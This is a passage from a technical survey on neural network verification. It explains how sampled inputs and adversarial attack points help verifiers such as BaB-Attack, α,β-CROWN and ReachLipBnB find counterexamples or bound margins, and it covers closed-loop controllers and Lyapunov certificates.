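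Serra and colleagues use samples for almost the whole task. Their aim is to compress networks without changing what they compute, by removing or merging stable neurons. Their algorithm, ISA, starts by running the training images through the network on a graphics processor. It keeps a list P of the neurons that no image has activated and a list Q of those that every image has activated. A single MIP then looks for an input that shows as many new phases as possible:

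maximise (sum of a over neurons in P) + (sum of 1 − a over neurons in Q).

Each solution with a positive total proves at least one more neuron unstable, and ISA removes it from P or Q. Once the optimiser proves that the maximum is 0, that single proof shows that every neuron still in P is always inactive and every neuron still in Q is always active.

The single ReLU in the earlier margin h switches on at x = 0.95, so a sample at x = 0 puts the neuron in P. The MIP then returns some x of at least 0.95, in the narrow interval that random starts often miss, and ISA removes the neuron from P.

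ISA's median speedup over the group's previous method was 83 times on MNIST, 183 times on CIFAR-10 and 137 times on CIFAR-100. The training images alone made ISA 3.2 times faster on the smallest MNIST networks, counting only runs that finished. ISA handled networks with 5 layers of 100 neurons or 2 layers of 800, but Serra and colleagues say that it cannot handle very large networks because it relies on MIP solving.

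These experiments cover all possible images, while a robustness check covers only a small ball around one image. A verifier would have to draw its samples from that ball, and the points an attack visits would serve as samples without extra computation.

Marabou also runs the network on samples to save work. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), it does this while tightening neuron bounds with linear programs, an optimisation the paper credits to NNV, the Vanderbilt verifier. The paper doesn't time this step separately. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 problems, but that test ran without the external solver that the linear programs need, so it doesn't measure the effect of sampling.

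The *NNV* (2020) paper describes a different way to save computation, which is to quickly estimate each neuron's range from the ranges of the underlying variables. A quick proven range can show that a neuron is stable and samples can show that it is unstable, so the verifier needs linear programs only for neurons that neither method settles.

### When samples show only one phase

A neuron that stays in one phase across every sample may still be unstable. If one input in a thousand puts it in the other phase, 1,000 random samples have a 37% chance of including no such input.

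Serra and colleagues measured this error by treating every neuron that kept one phase on the training images as stable. This classified 32% of neurons as stable on MNIST and 41% to 42% on the two CIFAR sets. On the test images, about 1.2% of those neurons were unstable for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 0.6% for CIFAR-10. The true error could be higher, because the test images are only another sample.

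They also used observed data to restrict the inputs themselves. MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image's total can range from 0 to 784, but they limited it to between 15 and 320, the range in the data. This cut the geometric mean running time by 17.7%. Unlike the distance cap, this restriction means the result holds only for images whose totals fall in that range.

One-sided samples are still useful for deciding what to try first. In *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021) count how often each ReLU is active on the training data and give a solver the most common combinations of phases first. They examine the less likely combinations later, which keeps the search complete. In their toy network, one of ten neurons was inactive on all 1,000 inputs and another was active on all of them. A verifier that guesses the phases and never checks the other combinations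 solves a much smaller MIP, but if that MIP has no solution, a counterexample may still exist among the excluded inputs.

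## Fixing neuron phases from the activation patterns of attack points

An attack point with a small positive margin neither proves nor disproves the property, but its activation pattern identifies one linear piece of the network, and finding the lowest margin on a single piece is easy. If many such points share a phase at some neuron, a counterexample may share it too. A search can fix those phases as a guess and then search over the phases of the remaining neurons.

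### The best input in one linear piece

Run the network on an attack point, and set sᵢ = 1 for each active neuron and sᵢ = 0 for each inactive one. With these values fixed, the violated example g becomes a straight line:

g(x) = (−0.45 + s₁ − s₃) + (−0.8 + 2s₁ − 2s₂ + 2s₃)x.

Each phase also limits x. For instance, s₂ = 1 requires x ≥ 0. Minimising the line within these limits is a linear program. Three neurons allow eight patterns, but only four of them contain a whole interval of inputs:

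| Pattern (s₁, s₂, s₃) | Inputs | g on this piece | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −1 to −0.5 | −0.45 − 0.8x | −0.05 at x = −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | −0.5 to 0 | 0.55 + 1.2x | −0.05 at x = −0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.55 − 0.8x | 0.15 at x = 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.5 to 1 | −0.45 + 1.2x | 0.15 at x = 0.5 |

The point x = −0.7 has a margin of 0.11, and one linear program moves it to the counterexample at x = −0.5. The point x = 0.8 moves only to x = 0.5, as in the Sherlock example.

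The same calculation works for deep networks. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, multiply the weight matrices of all layers together, inserting between consecutive matrices a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that removes the inactive neurons. The result is the exact linear function for that piece, and computing it takes only slightly more computation than running the network. Each hidden neuron adds one inequality, so a network with 2,000 hidden neurons gives a linear program with 2,000 inequalities plus the limits on the input.

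Croce and Hein look for the counterexample nearest to an image, so they minimise the distance to the image on each piece. This is a linear program if distance means the largest change to any pixel, and a quadratic program if it means Euclidean distance, which they use in their experiments.

The difficulty is choosing which piece to try next. Sherlock repeats its linear program from each new point. Croce and Hein found that moving to a neighbouring piece does not work for images, because the best point usually lies where many boundaries meet. The number of pieces touching such a point grows roughly exponentially with the number of boundaries.

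Their attack picks pieces at random instead. It starts from a counterexample found by DeepFool, a fast attack, and checks the piece that contains the original image. It then draws random points around the best counterexamples so far and solves the program for the piece that contains each point. It keeps up to ten counterexamples whose distance is within 1.5 times the best, so that the search doesn't narrow to one region too early. The published settings allow at most 1,531 pieces per image.

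On two digit classifiers with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, the attack matched the exact optimum for all 50 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, the strongest competitor at the time, found counterexamples that were 2.7% and 6.9% further away on average, and about 45% in the worst case. The new attack beat Carlini–Wagner in 17 of 18 experiments in total, by up to 9%.

In a network with thousands of neurons, 1,531 pieces are a tiny share of the total, and each piece tends to be small, so a point that PGD has already optimised has little room to improve within its own piece.

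### BaB-Attack and its candidate pool

*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022) fixes only some of the neuron phases.

BaB-Attack runs two searches in parallel. The top-down search starts at the root of the branch-and-bound tree, where no phase is fixed, and fixes more phases as it goes. The bottom-up search starts from the complete activation pattern of one attack point and frees some of its phases. Both searches add points to a shared candidate pool and use its statistics.

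The pool holds up to M attack points with the smallest positive margins. PGD with output-diversified starts fills it at the beginning, and new points come from three sources:

- PGD runs in the subproblems of the top-down search. α,β-CROWN starts these from the solutions it obtains while computing each proven bound, the combination suggested earlier for candidates from the relaxed problem.
- Solutions of the small MIPs that the top-down search creates.
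- Solutions of the small MIPs that the bottom-up search creates.

The pool keeps only points with distinct activation patterns, because otherwise restarts that descend into the same local minimum could fill it with near-copies. Zhang and colleagues also tried running PGD again from stored points, but this did not help because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

### Beam search from the root

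A verifier that always splits the subproblem with the worst bound tends to build a wide, shallow tree. Counterexamples are easiest to identify at the bottom of the tree, where every phase is fixed and the bound is exact. BaB-Attack therefore uses beam search, which keeps a limited number of subproblems at each stage and searches deeper from those.

Each round splits on D neurons at once, which turns one subproblem into 2ᴰ, and bounds all of them in a batch on a graphics processor. The search then draws K of them at random, without replacement, to continue with. A subproblem with a negative proven bound bᵢ has the probability

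pᵢ = exp(−T·bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−T·bⱼ),

where the sum runs over all subproblems with negative bounds. Subproblems with positive bounds have probability zero, because they cannot contain a counterexample.

The published experiments use D = 8, so each parent has 256 descendants, and K is the batch size divided by 256. With a batch of 4,096, the search would keep 16 subproblems per round. With 1,000 unstable neurons, it would take 125 rounds to reach the bottom of the tree.

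With T = 0.1, the draw is fairly even. A subproblem whose bound is lower by 1 is only 1.1 times as likely to be drawn, and one whose bound is lower by 10 is 2.7 times as likely. For the network k from the discussion of search order, the safe half had a bound of −0.30 and the half with a counterexample had a bound of −0.05. Worst-bound-first order always picks the safe half first, while this formula picks it first 51% of the time.

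The search loses any subproblem it does not draw, unless it backtracks. Zhang and colleagues note that backtracking would make the method complete, but could take an infeasible amount of time and memory with so many neurons. They chose to look for counterexamples as quickly as possible. ABONN and Oliva, by contrast, keep every open subproblem in the tree and can return to it.

BaB-Attack passes the most promising subproblems to a MIP solver before the beam reaches the bottom of the search tree, with the phases from the beam search already fixed. In the violated example, splitting the middle neuron gives bounds of −0.05 for its inactive side and 0.15 for its active side. Only the inactive side can be selected because its bound is negative, and a MIP restricted to it finds the counterexample at x = −0.5.

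Each small MIP has a time limit of 30 seconds for the smaller of two MNIST networks, 180 seconds for the larger one and 360 seconds for the CIFAR-10 networks. With up to eight threads and one hour per image, the solver can run about 80 MIPs on a CIFAR-10 problem if each runs to its limit.

### Diving with the phases the pool agrees on

Even after several rounds of beam search, most phases may still be free. Diving, a standard technique in integer programming, fixes more variables at once without exploring the alternatives. A general-purpose solver has no access to attack points when it dives, so BaB-Attack adds its own version of diving that uses them.

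Let sᵢ,ₘ be the phase of neuron i at pool point m. The agreement score is

c(i) = |Σₘ sᵢ,ₘ − M/2| / M + 0.5,

where M is the number of points in the pool. The score is the share of points that have the majority phase, so it is 1 if all agree and 0.5 if they are evenly divided. Diving fixes every neuron with c(i) ≥ C to its majority phase. With C = 0.9, nine points in ten have to agree. The published experiments use C = 1.0, which requires all of them to agree.

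Suppose the pool for the violated example contains x = 0.4, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.6. Their margins are 0.23, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.27, so all four are plausible near misses.

| Neuron | x = 0.4 | x = 0.45 | x = 0.55 | x = 0.6 | c(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x + 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | \|4 − 2\|/4 + 0.5 = 1 |
| ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | \|4 − 2\|/4 + 0.5 = 1 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | \|2 − 2\|/4 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

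With C = 1.0, diving fixes the first two neurons as active and leaves the last one free. This restricts the search to x ≥ 0, where the lowest margin is 0.15. The middle neuron is inactive at the counterexample x = −0.5, so the restricted search cannot find it. That neuron is active at all four points only because they lie in the same valley.

Requiring distinct activation patterns would leave only two of these points, x = 0.45 and x = 0.55, and would not change the scores. The rule removes duplicates within a valley but cannot add points from other valleys.

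Diving can also undo a correct choice by the beam search, because the small MIP contains the constraints from both. If the beam search has chosen the inactive side of the middle neuron, where the counterexample is, and the pool then fixes that neuron as active, the MIP has no solution.

In the full method, the PGD run on the inactive side would probably find the counterexample first. If it stopped early at x = −0.45, where the margin is 0.01, that point would enter the pool. With x = −0.45, 0.45 and 0.55 in the pool, the neurons' scores are 1, 0.67 and 0.67. At C = 1.0 only the first neuron stays fixed, so the search covers x ≥ −0.5, which includes the counterexample. At C = 0.6, diving would again fix the middle neuron as active and exclude the counterexample.

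Masked gradients cause the same problem. If every restart on the margin h misses the short stretch where its neuron is active, the neuron is inactive at every attack point, and diving rules out the only phase that contains a counterexample.

Because the phases are guesses, a MIP without a solution does not rule out counterexamples among the inputs that diving excluded. BaB-Attack can therefore falsify a property, but it cannot verify one this way.

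### Neighbourhood search around an attack point

Large neighbourhood search is another borrowing from integer programming. It takes a known solution, frees some of its variables, keeps the rest fixed and solves the smaller problem exactly. BaB-Attack uses a pool point with a small margin as the reference and gives each neuron the phase it has at that point. It then frees the neurons on which the pool disagrees most, which are those with

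1 − c(i) ≥ C̄,

where C̄ is a second threshold, between 0 and 0.5.

With the four-point pool, only the last neuron is free. Starting from x = 0.45, the MIP searches from 0 to 1 and returns x = 0.5, where the margin of 0.15 is lower than any in the pool. The search still cannot reach the counterexample.

With x = −0.45 in the pool, the middle neuron is also free. The MIP then covers three linear pieces, from −0.5 to 1, and finds the counterexample at x = −0.5, even if the reference is x = 0.45, from which PGD would descend to x = 0.5. A gradient method starting there would have to climb over the peak at x = 0, where the margin is 0.55, to reach the counterexample. The peak does not stop the MIP, because it compares the pieces directly.

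If a MIP returns a point that is not a counterexample, the point goes into the pool and can start another round.

Zhang and colleagues set C̄ to 0.0. Taken literally, this would free every neuron, because 1 − c(i) is never negative, and the MIP would be as large as the original problem. They presumably free only the neurons whose phase differs among the pool points.

On that reading, diving and neighbourhood search both fix the phases on which the whole pool agrees, so the choice of reference point does not affect which phases are fixed. The top-down MIPs differ only in that they must also respect the splits from the beam search.

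The MIPs can therefore do little to correct a wrong unanimous phase, because their solutions have to respect it. The exception is a solution exactly on the boundary between two phases, where rounding may decide which phase the verifier reads. Otherwise, only the PGD runs in the beam search can produce a point with a different phase.

### Results on hard images

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues screened the 10,000 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10 on each of eight networks. They first ran two versions of multi-targeted PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, and then AutoAttack. Finally, they ran α,β-CROWN on the images that survived, and the ones it could not verify were the hard cases.

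The comparison was with Gurobi, which solved the full mixed-integer program. Zhang and colleagues gave it tight neuron limits from α,β-CROWN's bounding method, which made it a stronger baseline than earlier MIP attacks. Both methods had eight processor cores and one hour per image. The table gives the number of hard cases that each one falsified and its average time on those:

| Network | Hard cases | MIP solver | Average time | BaB-Attack | Average time |
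|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 | 66 s | 20 | 36 s |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 | 2,210 s | 32 | 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 151 | 3 | 989 s | 3 | 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 265 | 1 | 867 s | 1 | 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 914 | 3 | 1,852 s | 6 | 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 | 938 s | 26 | 66 s |

BaB-Attack never found fewer counterexamples than the MIP solver, and it was about 13 and 14 times faster on the two networks with the largest gains. The average times cover different images, because each includes only the images that the method falsified. BaB-Attack also ran on a graphics processor, which the solver could not use.

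In total, BaB-Attack falsified 88 of the 3,200 hard cases, less than 3%, so it had little effect on measured robustness. The MIP solver falsified 56. On network F, α,β-CROWN had verified 900 of the 10,000 images and attacks that used less compute had failed on 2,107, so the true robust accuracy lay between 9.00% and 21.07%. The 26 new counterexamples lowered the upper bound to 20.81%.

Some of the remaining cases may have no counterexample. For network A, Zhang and colleagues report results of the later component tests out of 20 images instead of 47. They do not explain the smaller number, but it suggests that the exact solver had proved the other 27 safe.

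Other attacks on the inputs did much worse on the same hard cases. Square, which randomly changes square patches of the image, was the best of six. With 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, it broke four cases on network A, three on network B and none on the CIFAR-10 networks. A stronger setting of AutoAttack broke two cases on network A and none elsewhere.

On images that it failed to break, BaB-Attack also achieved noticeably smaller margins than PGD and AutoAttack on the four networks that Zhang and colleagues plotted. This improvement matters only in the optimisation task.

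Training had made the other two networks, G and H, easy to verify, so the screening left the method no hard cases on G and only one on H. Running the faster attacks first generally makes sense, because they usually take seconds, while a beam search easily takes minutes.

### Which parts did the work

Zhang and colleagues tested the components separately on the two MNIST networks:

| Version | Network A, of 20 | Network B, of 616 |
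|---|---|---|
| Beam search with random choices | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by proven bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

Neighbourhood search contributed most. On network B it raised the number of counterexamples from 6 to 31, while diving raised it from 6 to 10. Adding diving to neighbourhood search gave only one more. Guidance by proven bounds doubled the successes on network A but added just two on network B, which only weakly supports the idea that a very negative bound indicates a counterexample.

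No version ran neighbourhood search without beam search, so the test does not show how much neighbourhood search relies on the points that beam search adds to the pool.

If the two heuristics do fix the same unanimous phases, something else must explain their very different results. The top-down MIPs must also satisfy the splits from the beam search, and many of those splits may have been wrong on network B, in which case the phases shared by the whole pool would be the better guesses. The two searches may also have had time to solve different numbers of MIPs, which could explain part of the difference.

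### α,β-CROWN since 2022

Zhang and colleagues announced in their 2022 conference slides that they had integrated BaB-Attack into α,β-CROWN, but published descriptions of the verifier give it little prominence. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) reproduce the α,β-CROWN team's summary from the same summer. The summary covers bound propagation, branch and bound, cuts, and a MIP formulation for smaller networks, but does not mention BaB-Attack.

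The same is true of the team's summaries for 2025, in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and for 2026. These summaries are short, so the omission does not show that the developers removed the code, but it does suggest that the competition entries get most of their results from other methods.

The MIP formulation that remains in the summaries is close to the baseline that BaB-Attack outperformed. It finds counterexamples more slowly, but it can also verify a property, which fixing guessed phases cannot do.

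The competition's time limits are another likely reason. According to figures from Ladner and colleagues, the two largest image benchmarks from the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet collections allow about 100 seconds per instance on average, and the CORA benchmark allows 30. BaB-Attack's successful runs took between 36 and 167 seconds on average, after quick attacks and the verifier had failed. Speed mattered even more in 2022, when the fastest tool on each instance received two extra points.

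For control problems, guessed phases help little in the pipeline that Li and colleagues describe. These problems have only a few input coordinates to split, so the parts of the input region soon become small enough for PGD to search well.

Newer work on α,β-CROWN narrows the search by discarding only regions proven to contain no counterexample. Clip-and-Verify, the input-shrinking method described earlier, was added to the verifier in 2025 and also tightens the neuron limits. The team reports that it can cut both problem size and running time by more than half on neural Lyapunov functions, which certify the stability of a controlled system. Diving can discard far more at once, but it may discard the counterexample too.

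None of the thirteen 2026 entrants describes fixing phases from the activation patterns of attack points. Several verifiers instead use a point to decide which neuron to split. PeregriNN, a 2022 entrant from the University of California, Irvine, used the solution of its linear program to help choose which ReLUs to fix.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) compares three ways to obtain such a point. A linear program gives the exact minimum of the relaxed margin but is too slow to run on thousands of subproblems in parallel. PGD is a common alternative, but its result varies between runs and may have little to do with where the relaxation is loose. The paper uses the input that minimises the linear lower bound. This input can be computed in closed form as soon as bound propagation finishes, and it is the same every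 time.

In the violated example, the lines with α₁ = 1 and α₃ = 0 gave the candidate x = −1, where the bound is 1 below the true margin. This gap comes entirely from the lower line of the first neuron, so a rule that splits the neuron with the loosest relaxation at this point would choose that neuron, and the split exposes the counterexample at x = −0.5. If the point had been misleading, the verifier would have wasted a split but kept both sides in the search.

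## Closed-loop systems: simulated trajectories against proven reachable sets

When a network controls a physical system, its outputs affect its later inputs. The controller computes an action from the current state, the plant (the system under control) moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Requirements for such a closed loop usually concern a whole trajectory, the sequence of states that follows from one starting point.

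### Many time steps as one function

Let g(x) be the state that follows x after one cycle of controller and plant. After T steps the state is

x_T = g(g(…g(x₀)…)), with g applied T times.

The unrolled closed loop contains T copies of the controller and the plant, but its only input is the initial state x₀. If m(x) is a margin for a single state, positive when the state is allowed, then the margin for "stay safe throughout" is the smallest m(x_t) along the trajectory, and the margin for "reach the goal at some point" is the largest. Simulating the system from any allowed initial state therefore gives an achieved value of the margin.

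*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes two ways to check such requirements. A verifier can compute the reachable sets and test whether they touch a forbidden region, or it can add the requirement to the unrolled function as extra layers and bound the resulting number. The second way can be tighter. For example, in one standard problem, the distance to the car ahead must exceed 10 plus 1.4 times the car's own speed. Both sides depend on that speed, and computing a separate range for each side ignores this connection.

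A one-dimensional system with a single neuron is enough to show how the bounds behave:

g(x) = x − 0.5ReLU(x).

Each step halves a positive state and leaves a negative one unchanged. Suppose x₀ lies between −1 and 1, and the state after two steps must be below 0.5. The margin is f(x₀) = 0.5 − x₂, and three simulations give three achieved values:

| x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 |
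| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Gradients through the time steps

By the chain rule, the gradient of the final state with respect to the initial state is the product of the gradients of the individual steps. In the example, each step has slope 0.5 for a positive state and 1 for a negative one. The margin therefore has slope −0.25 for positive x₀ and −1 for negative x₀. Both slopes are negative, so PGD moves right from every start and ends at x₀ = 1, where the margin reaches its true minimum.

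Over a long horizon the product can become very small or very large. After 20 steps, the slope for positive x₀ is about one millionth. An update that uses only the sign of the gradient still moves in the right direction, but the margin hardly changes as it does.

Large slopes do more harm. In the system x′ = 2x − 4ReLU(x − 0.5) on [0, 1], the next state rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. After ten steps, the final state as a function of the initial state has 512 peaks and slopes of ±1,024. The gradient points only to the nearest peak, and a step of an eighth of the interval skips 64 peaks.

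Some controllers also make discrete decisions. VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, picks the highest-scoring of nine advisories every second. A small change in the state usually leaves the advisory the same, so the gradient doesn't show which change would switch it.

Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *BaB-ND*, give some evidence of how gradient search weakens with the horizon. They planned robot actions with a small network that predicts the next state, and compared gradient descent with an exact mixed-integer solver. For the same 232-parameter model, the costs were:

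| Steps planned | Exact optimum | Gradient descent | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.359 | 30.362 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 22.154 | 22.324 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 15.607 | 17.068 | 9.4% |

Two methods that sample action sequences and concentrate on the better ones matched the exact optimum to within 0.0001 in every case. In planning, each extra step lengthens the chain of gradients and also enlarges the search space by adding actions to optimise, so the table shows the combined effect of both. In an attack on initial states, extra steps only lengthen the chain.

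The attack's computation also grows with the horizon. On a system that runs for 50 steps, each of the 6,400 gradient computations in α,β-CROWN's default attack passes through 50 copies of the controller, for a total of 320,000 controller passes.

### Why unstable neurons multiply

Unrolling a controller with n neurons over T steps gives a function with nT neurons. The example has one ReLU, but over two steps the verifier has to treat two as unstable, because x₀ ranges from −1 to 1 and x₁ from −1 to 0.5. Over T steps there are T unstable neurons and up to 2ᵀ activation patterns.

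How many of these patterns occur depends on the system. In the example, a state never changes sign, so only two patterns occur, however long the horizon is. In the system with 512 peaks, all 1,024 patterns of the ten neurons occur.

*Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that T copies of the network can make exact verification intractable. Shen and colleagues point out that in bound propagation, the time to compute bounds on every neuron grows with the square of the number of layers, and relaxation errors accumulate. For long plans, they found the resulting bounds too loose to discard anything.

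### From one step to a reachable set

The simplest way to avoid T copies is to bound one step at a time. The verifier encloses all states after the first step in a box, uses that box as the input set for the next step, and continues. Li and colleagues use this method in their tutorial on α,β-CROWN.

Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds for the example. For x₀ between −1 and 1, the term −0.5ReLU(x₀) lies between −0.5 and 0, so the computed range for x₁ is −1.5 to 1. The lower bound of −1.5 is unattainable because it combines x₀ = −1 with ReLU(x₀) = 1, which would require x₀ = 1. Repeating the calculation gives a range of −2 to 1 for x₂.

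Linear bound propagation keeps the connection between a state and its ReLU. For the upper edge it uses ReLU(z) ≥ z at both steps:

x₂ ≤ 0.5x₁ ≤ 0.25x₀ ≤ 0.25.

For the lower edge it uses the upper lines of the two triangles, ReLU(x₀) ≤ 0.5(x₀ + 1) and ReLU(x₁) ≤ (x₁ + 1)/3:

x₂ ≥ (5/6)x₁ − 1/6 ≥ 0.625x₀ − 0.375 ≥ −1.

| Method | States after two steps | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Three simulations | from −1 to 0.25 | achieved value 0.25 |
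| Interval arithmetic, step by step | within [−2, 1] | proven bound −0.5 |
| Linear bounds through the unrolled function | within [−1, 0.25] | proven bound 0.25 |

The linear bounds verify the property and close the gap at both edges. Unrolling is not needed in this example, because linear bounds applied one step at a time give [−1, 0.5] and then the same [−1, 0.25].

Unrolling helps when a system has several state variables. Suppose a state (p, q) moves to ((p + q)/2, (p − q)/2) at each step, and p and q both start between −1 and 1. After one step the true reachable set is a diamond, and the smallest box around it is the original square. A verifier that stores a box after every step therefore gets the same square each time. Unrolling two steps into one function gives exactly (p/2, q/2). After ten steps, the true set extends only 1/32 from zero in each direction, while the step-by-step box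 still extends 1. This growth in error from enclosing a set in an ill-fitting shape is called the wrapping effect.

Whether unrolling helps depends on the system and the bounding method. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) cites earlier work that gives conditions under which unrolling produces less conservative sets. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a compromise that unrolls m steps at a time and restarts from the enclosing set. This remains sound because the enclosing set contains every state the system can be in at that step. The method yields sets only at multiples of m, so the verifier needs separate bounds for the steps in between.

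An attack that starts from an enclosing set can find a false counterexample. In the example, interval arithmetic allows x₁ = −1.5, and a simulation from there ends at x₂ = −1.5. If the requirement were x₂ > −1.2, this would look like a counterexample, but no initial state in [−1, 1] leads there. Only a trajectory that begins in the initial set gives an achieved value for the closed loop.

### Reading the gap

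With e for the looseness of the proven bound and δ for the amount by which the best simulation misses the true minimum, as before, the gap is e + δ. It limits each error, but cannot show how much of it comes from either one. Two runs on the example give the same gap for opposite reasons:

| Proven bound | Best simulation | Gap | e | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, from intervals | 0.25, from x₀ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
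| 0.25, from linear bounds | 1.0, from x₀ = −0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A user who doesn't know the true minimum can learn more about the gap only by improving the achieved value or the proven bound. If a new simulation lowers the achieved value by 0.3, at least 0.3 of the old gap came from weak sampling. If a tighter method raises the proven bound by 0.3, at least that much came from a loose proof. If extra effort improves neither, the cause remains unknown.

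### ReachLipBnB

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022), in *ReachLipBnB*, put sampled values inside a branch-and-bound method for reachable sets. Their bounds rest on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how much a function can change per unit of distance. For a box with centre c and diagonal d, no point is further than d/2 from the centre, so

f(c) − L·d/2 ≤ minimum over the box ≤ f(c).

A single run of the network gives both an achieved value and a proven bound. The method computes L once, with a semidefinite program (a type of convex optimisation problem), and reuses it for every smaller box.

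The margin f in the example has L = 1. Splitting in half and then splitting the right half again gives:

| Interval | Centre | Achieved value at centre | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| [−1, 0] | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| [0, 1] | 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |

The verifier discards the left half immediately because its bound of 0.5 exceeds the achieved value of 0.375. After the last split every bound is positive, so the property holds. If the verifier uses only the centres, the gap is 0.25. The simulation from x₀ = 1 lowers the incumbent from 0.3125 to 0.25, which reduces the gap to 0.1875.

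ReachLipBnB uses simulated trajectories to set its starting incumbent. Its algorithm takes the smallest of the sampled values, although the description in the paper's text uses the largest, which would be valid but weak in a minimisation.

The method also uses the trajectories to choose the shape of the enclosing sets. At each time step, it applies principal component analysis to the simulated states to find the directions in which they spread most, then encloses the reachable set in a box aligned with those directions. This suits a long, thin set that lies diagonally, but it would not help with the diamond above, which spreads equally in all directions.

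Entesari and colleagues tested the method on a double integrator, a point mass whose position and velocity the controller steers through its acceleration. The controller had hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, and the analysis covered five time steps. The table gives average run times over 100 runs and the number of branches at three tolerances for the gap:

| Version | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.01 | Gap 0.001 |
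|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 s, 1,100 | 1.20 s, 4,300 | 1.52 s, 8,800 |
| With tighter bounds from an extra split | 1.06 s, 500 | 1.57 s, 2,300 | 2.38 s, 5,200 |
| Controller trained for a smaller L | 0.95 s, 200 | 1.06 s, 1,500 | 1.23 s, 2,900 |

Making the tolerance 100 times smaller added only about half a second to the standard version's running time. Most of the remaining second was probably spent computing the Lipschitz constants, which takes the same time at any tolerance. Reach-LP, an earlier method that also uses samples to divide up the initial set, took 0.89 seconds, and Reach-SDP took 2.01 seconds.

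The experiments don't include a run without the simulated trajectories, so they don't show how much the starting incumbent or the rotated boxes contributed. A second closed-loop test covered 12 steps of a six-dimensional quadrotor from a very small initial box, but the paper gives the result only as a plot.

The tolerance also applies to only one step and one direction at a time. From the second step on, the method minimises over a set that encloses the reachable states, so the centre of a box may be a state the system never visits. The objective value at that centre is a correct incumbent for that step's problem, but a gap of 0.001 doesn't mean the final reachable set is accurate to 0.001.

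### Certificates that look one step ahead

Another approach avoids the long horizon by using a Lyapunov function V, which is positive everywhere except at the target state, where it is zero. If V falls by a fixed fraction κ at every step, every trajectory that stays in the region converges to the target. The verifier then only has to check one step, with one copy of the controller.

The condition usually holds only near the target, in the set where V is below some level ρ, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets. Li and colleagues therefore check a combined condition for every x in a surrounding box B:

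either V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) lies in B.

States outside the level set satisfy the condition automatically. For states inside it, V must decrease and the next state must stay in the box, so trajectories never leave the level set. Li and colleagues give similar conditions for continuous time, for bounded disturbances and for barrier functions, which prove that a system never leaves a safe set.

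These conditions are easier to attack than trajectories, because the gradient passes through only one step. But a counterexample shows only that the certificate fails at some state, and the system may still behave as required. In the two-variable example, every trajectory converges to zero. With V equal to the larger of |p| and |q|, the state (1, 1) moves to (1, 0), so V stays at 1 and the condition fails. With V = p² + q², V halves at every step and the condition holds for κ = 0.5.

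At the target state, V is zero before and after the step, so the margin is exactly zero and an attack on a strict inequality would return the target as a violation. One of the tutorial's examples avoids this by allowing a tolerance of one millionth. For continuous time, the tutorial instead excludes a small region around the target.

Counterexample-guided synthesis also uses counterexamples to a certificate as training data. An attack finds states where the condition fails, the designer retrains the controller and V on them, and the process repeats. Li and colleagues report that training directly on the verifier's proven bounds produced a model for a two-dimensional quadrotor that was five times faster to verify.

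The neural network competition includes two control benchmarks of this one-step kind, lsnc_relu for Lyapunov functions and cersyve for learned functions that mark out a safe set. Neither tests attacks or bounds over long horizons. In the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN was entered in both, while ACT, the verifier with the counterexample-first search order, is listed only for cersyve of the two.

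### BaB-ND: planning with estimated bounds

The planner by Shen and colleagues shares an author, Huan Zhang, with α,β-CROWN. Like α,β-CROWN's minimise mode, it minimises an objective, here over sequences of robot actions, but it gives up the guarantee for speed. Shen and colleagues argue that planning needs a good solution, and that lower bounds are useful only for deciding where to look.

The planner changes bound propagation in two ways. It stops the backward pass at an intermediate layer instead of continuing to the input, and it takes each neuron's range from the samples it has already evaluated. Both changes save time and give tighter estimates, but the sampled range can be too narrow, so the result is no longer a proven bound.

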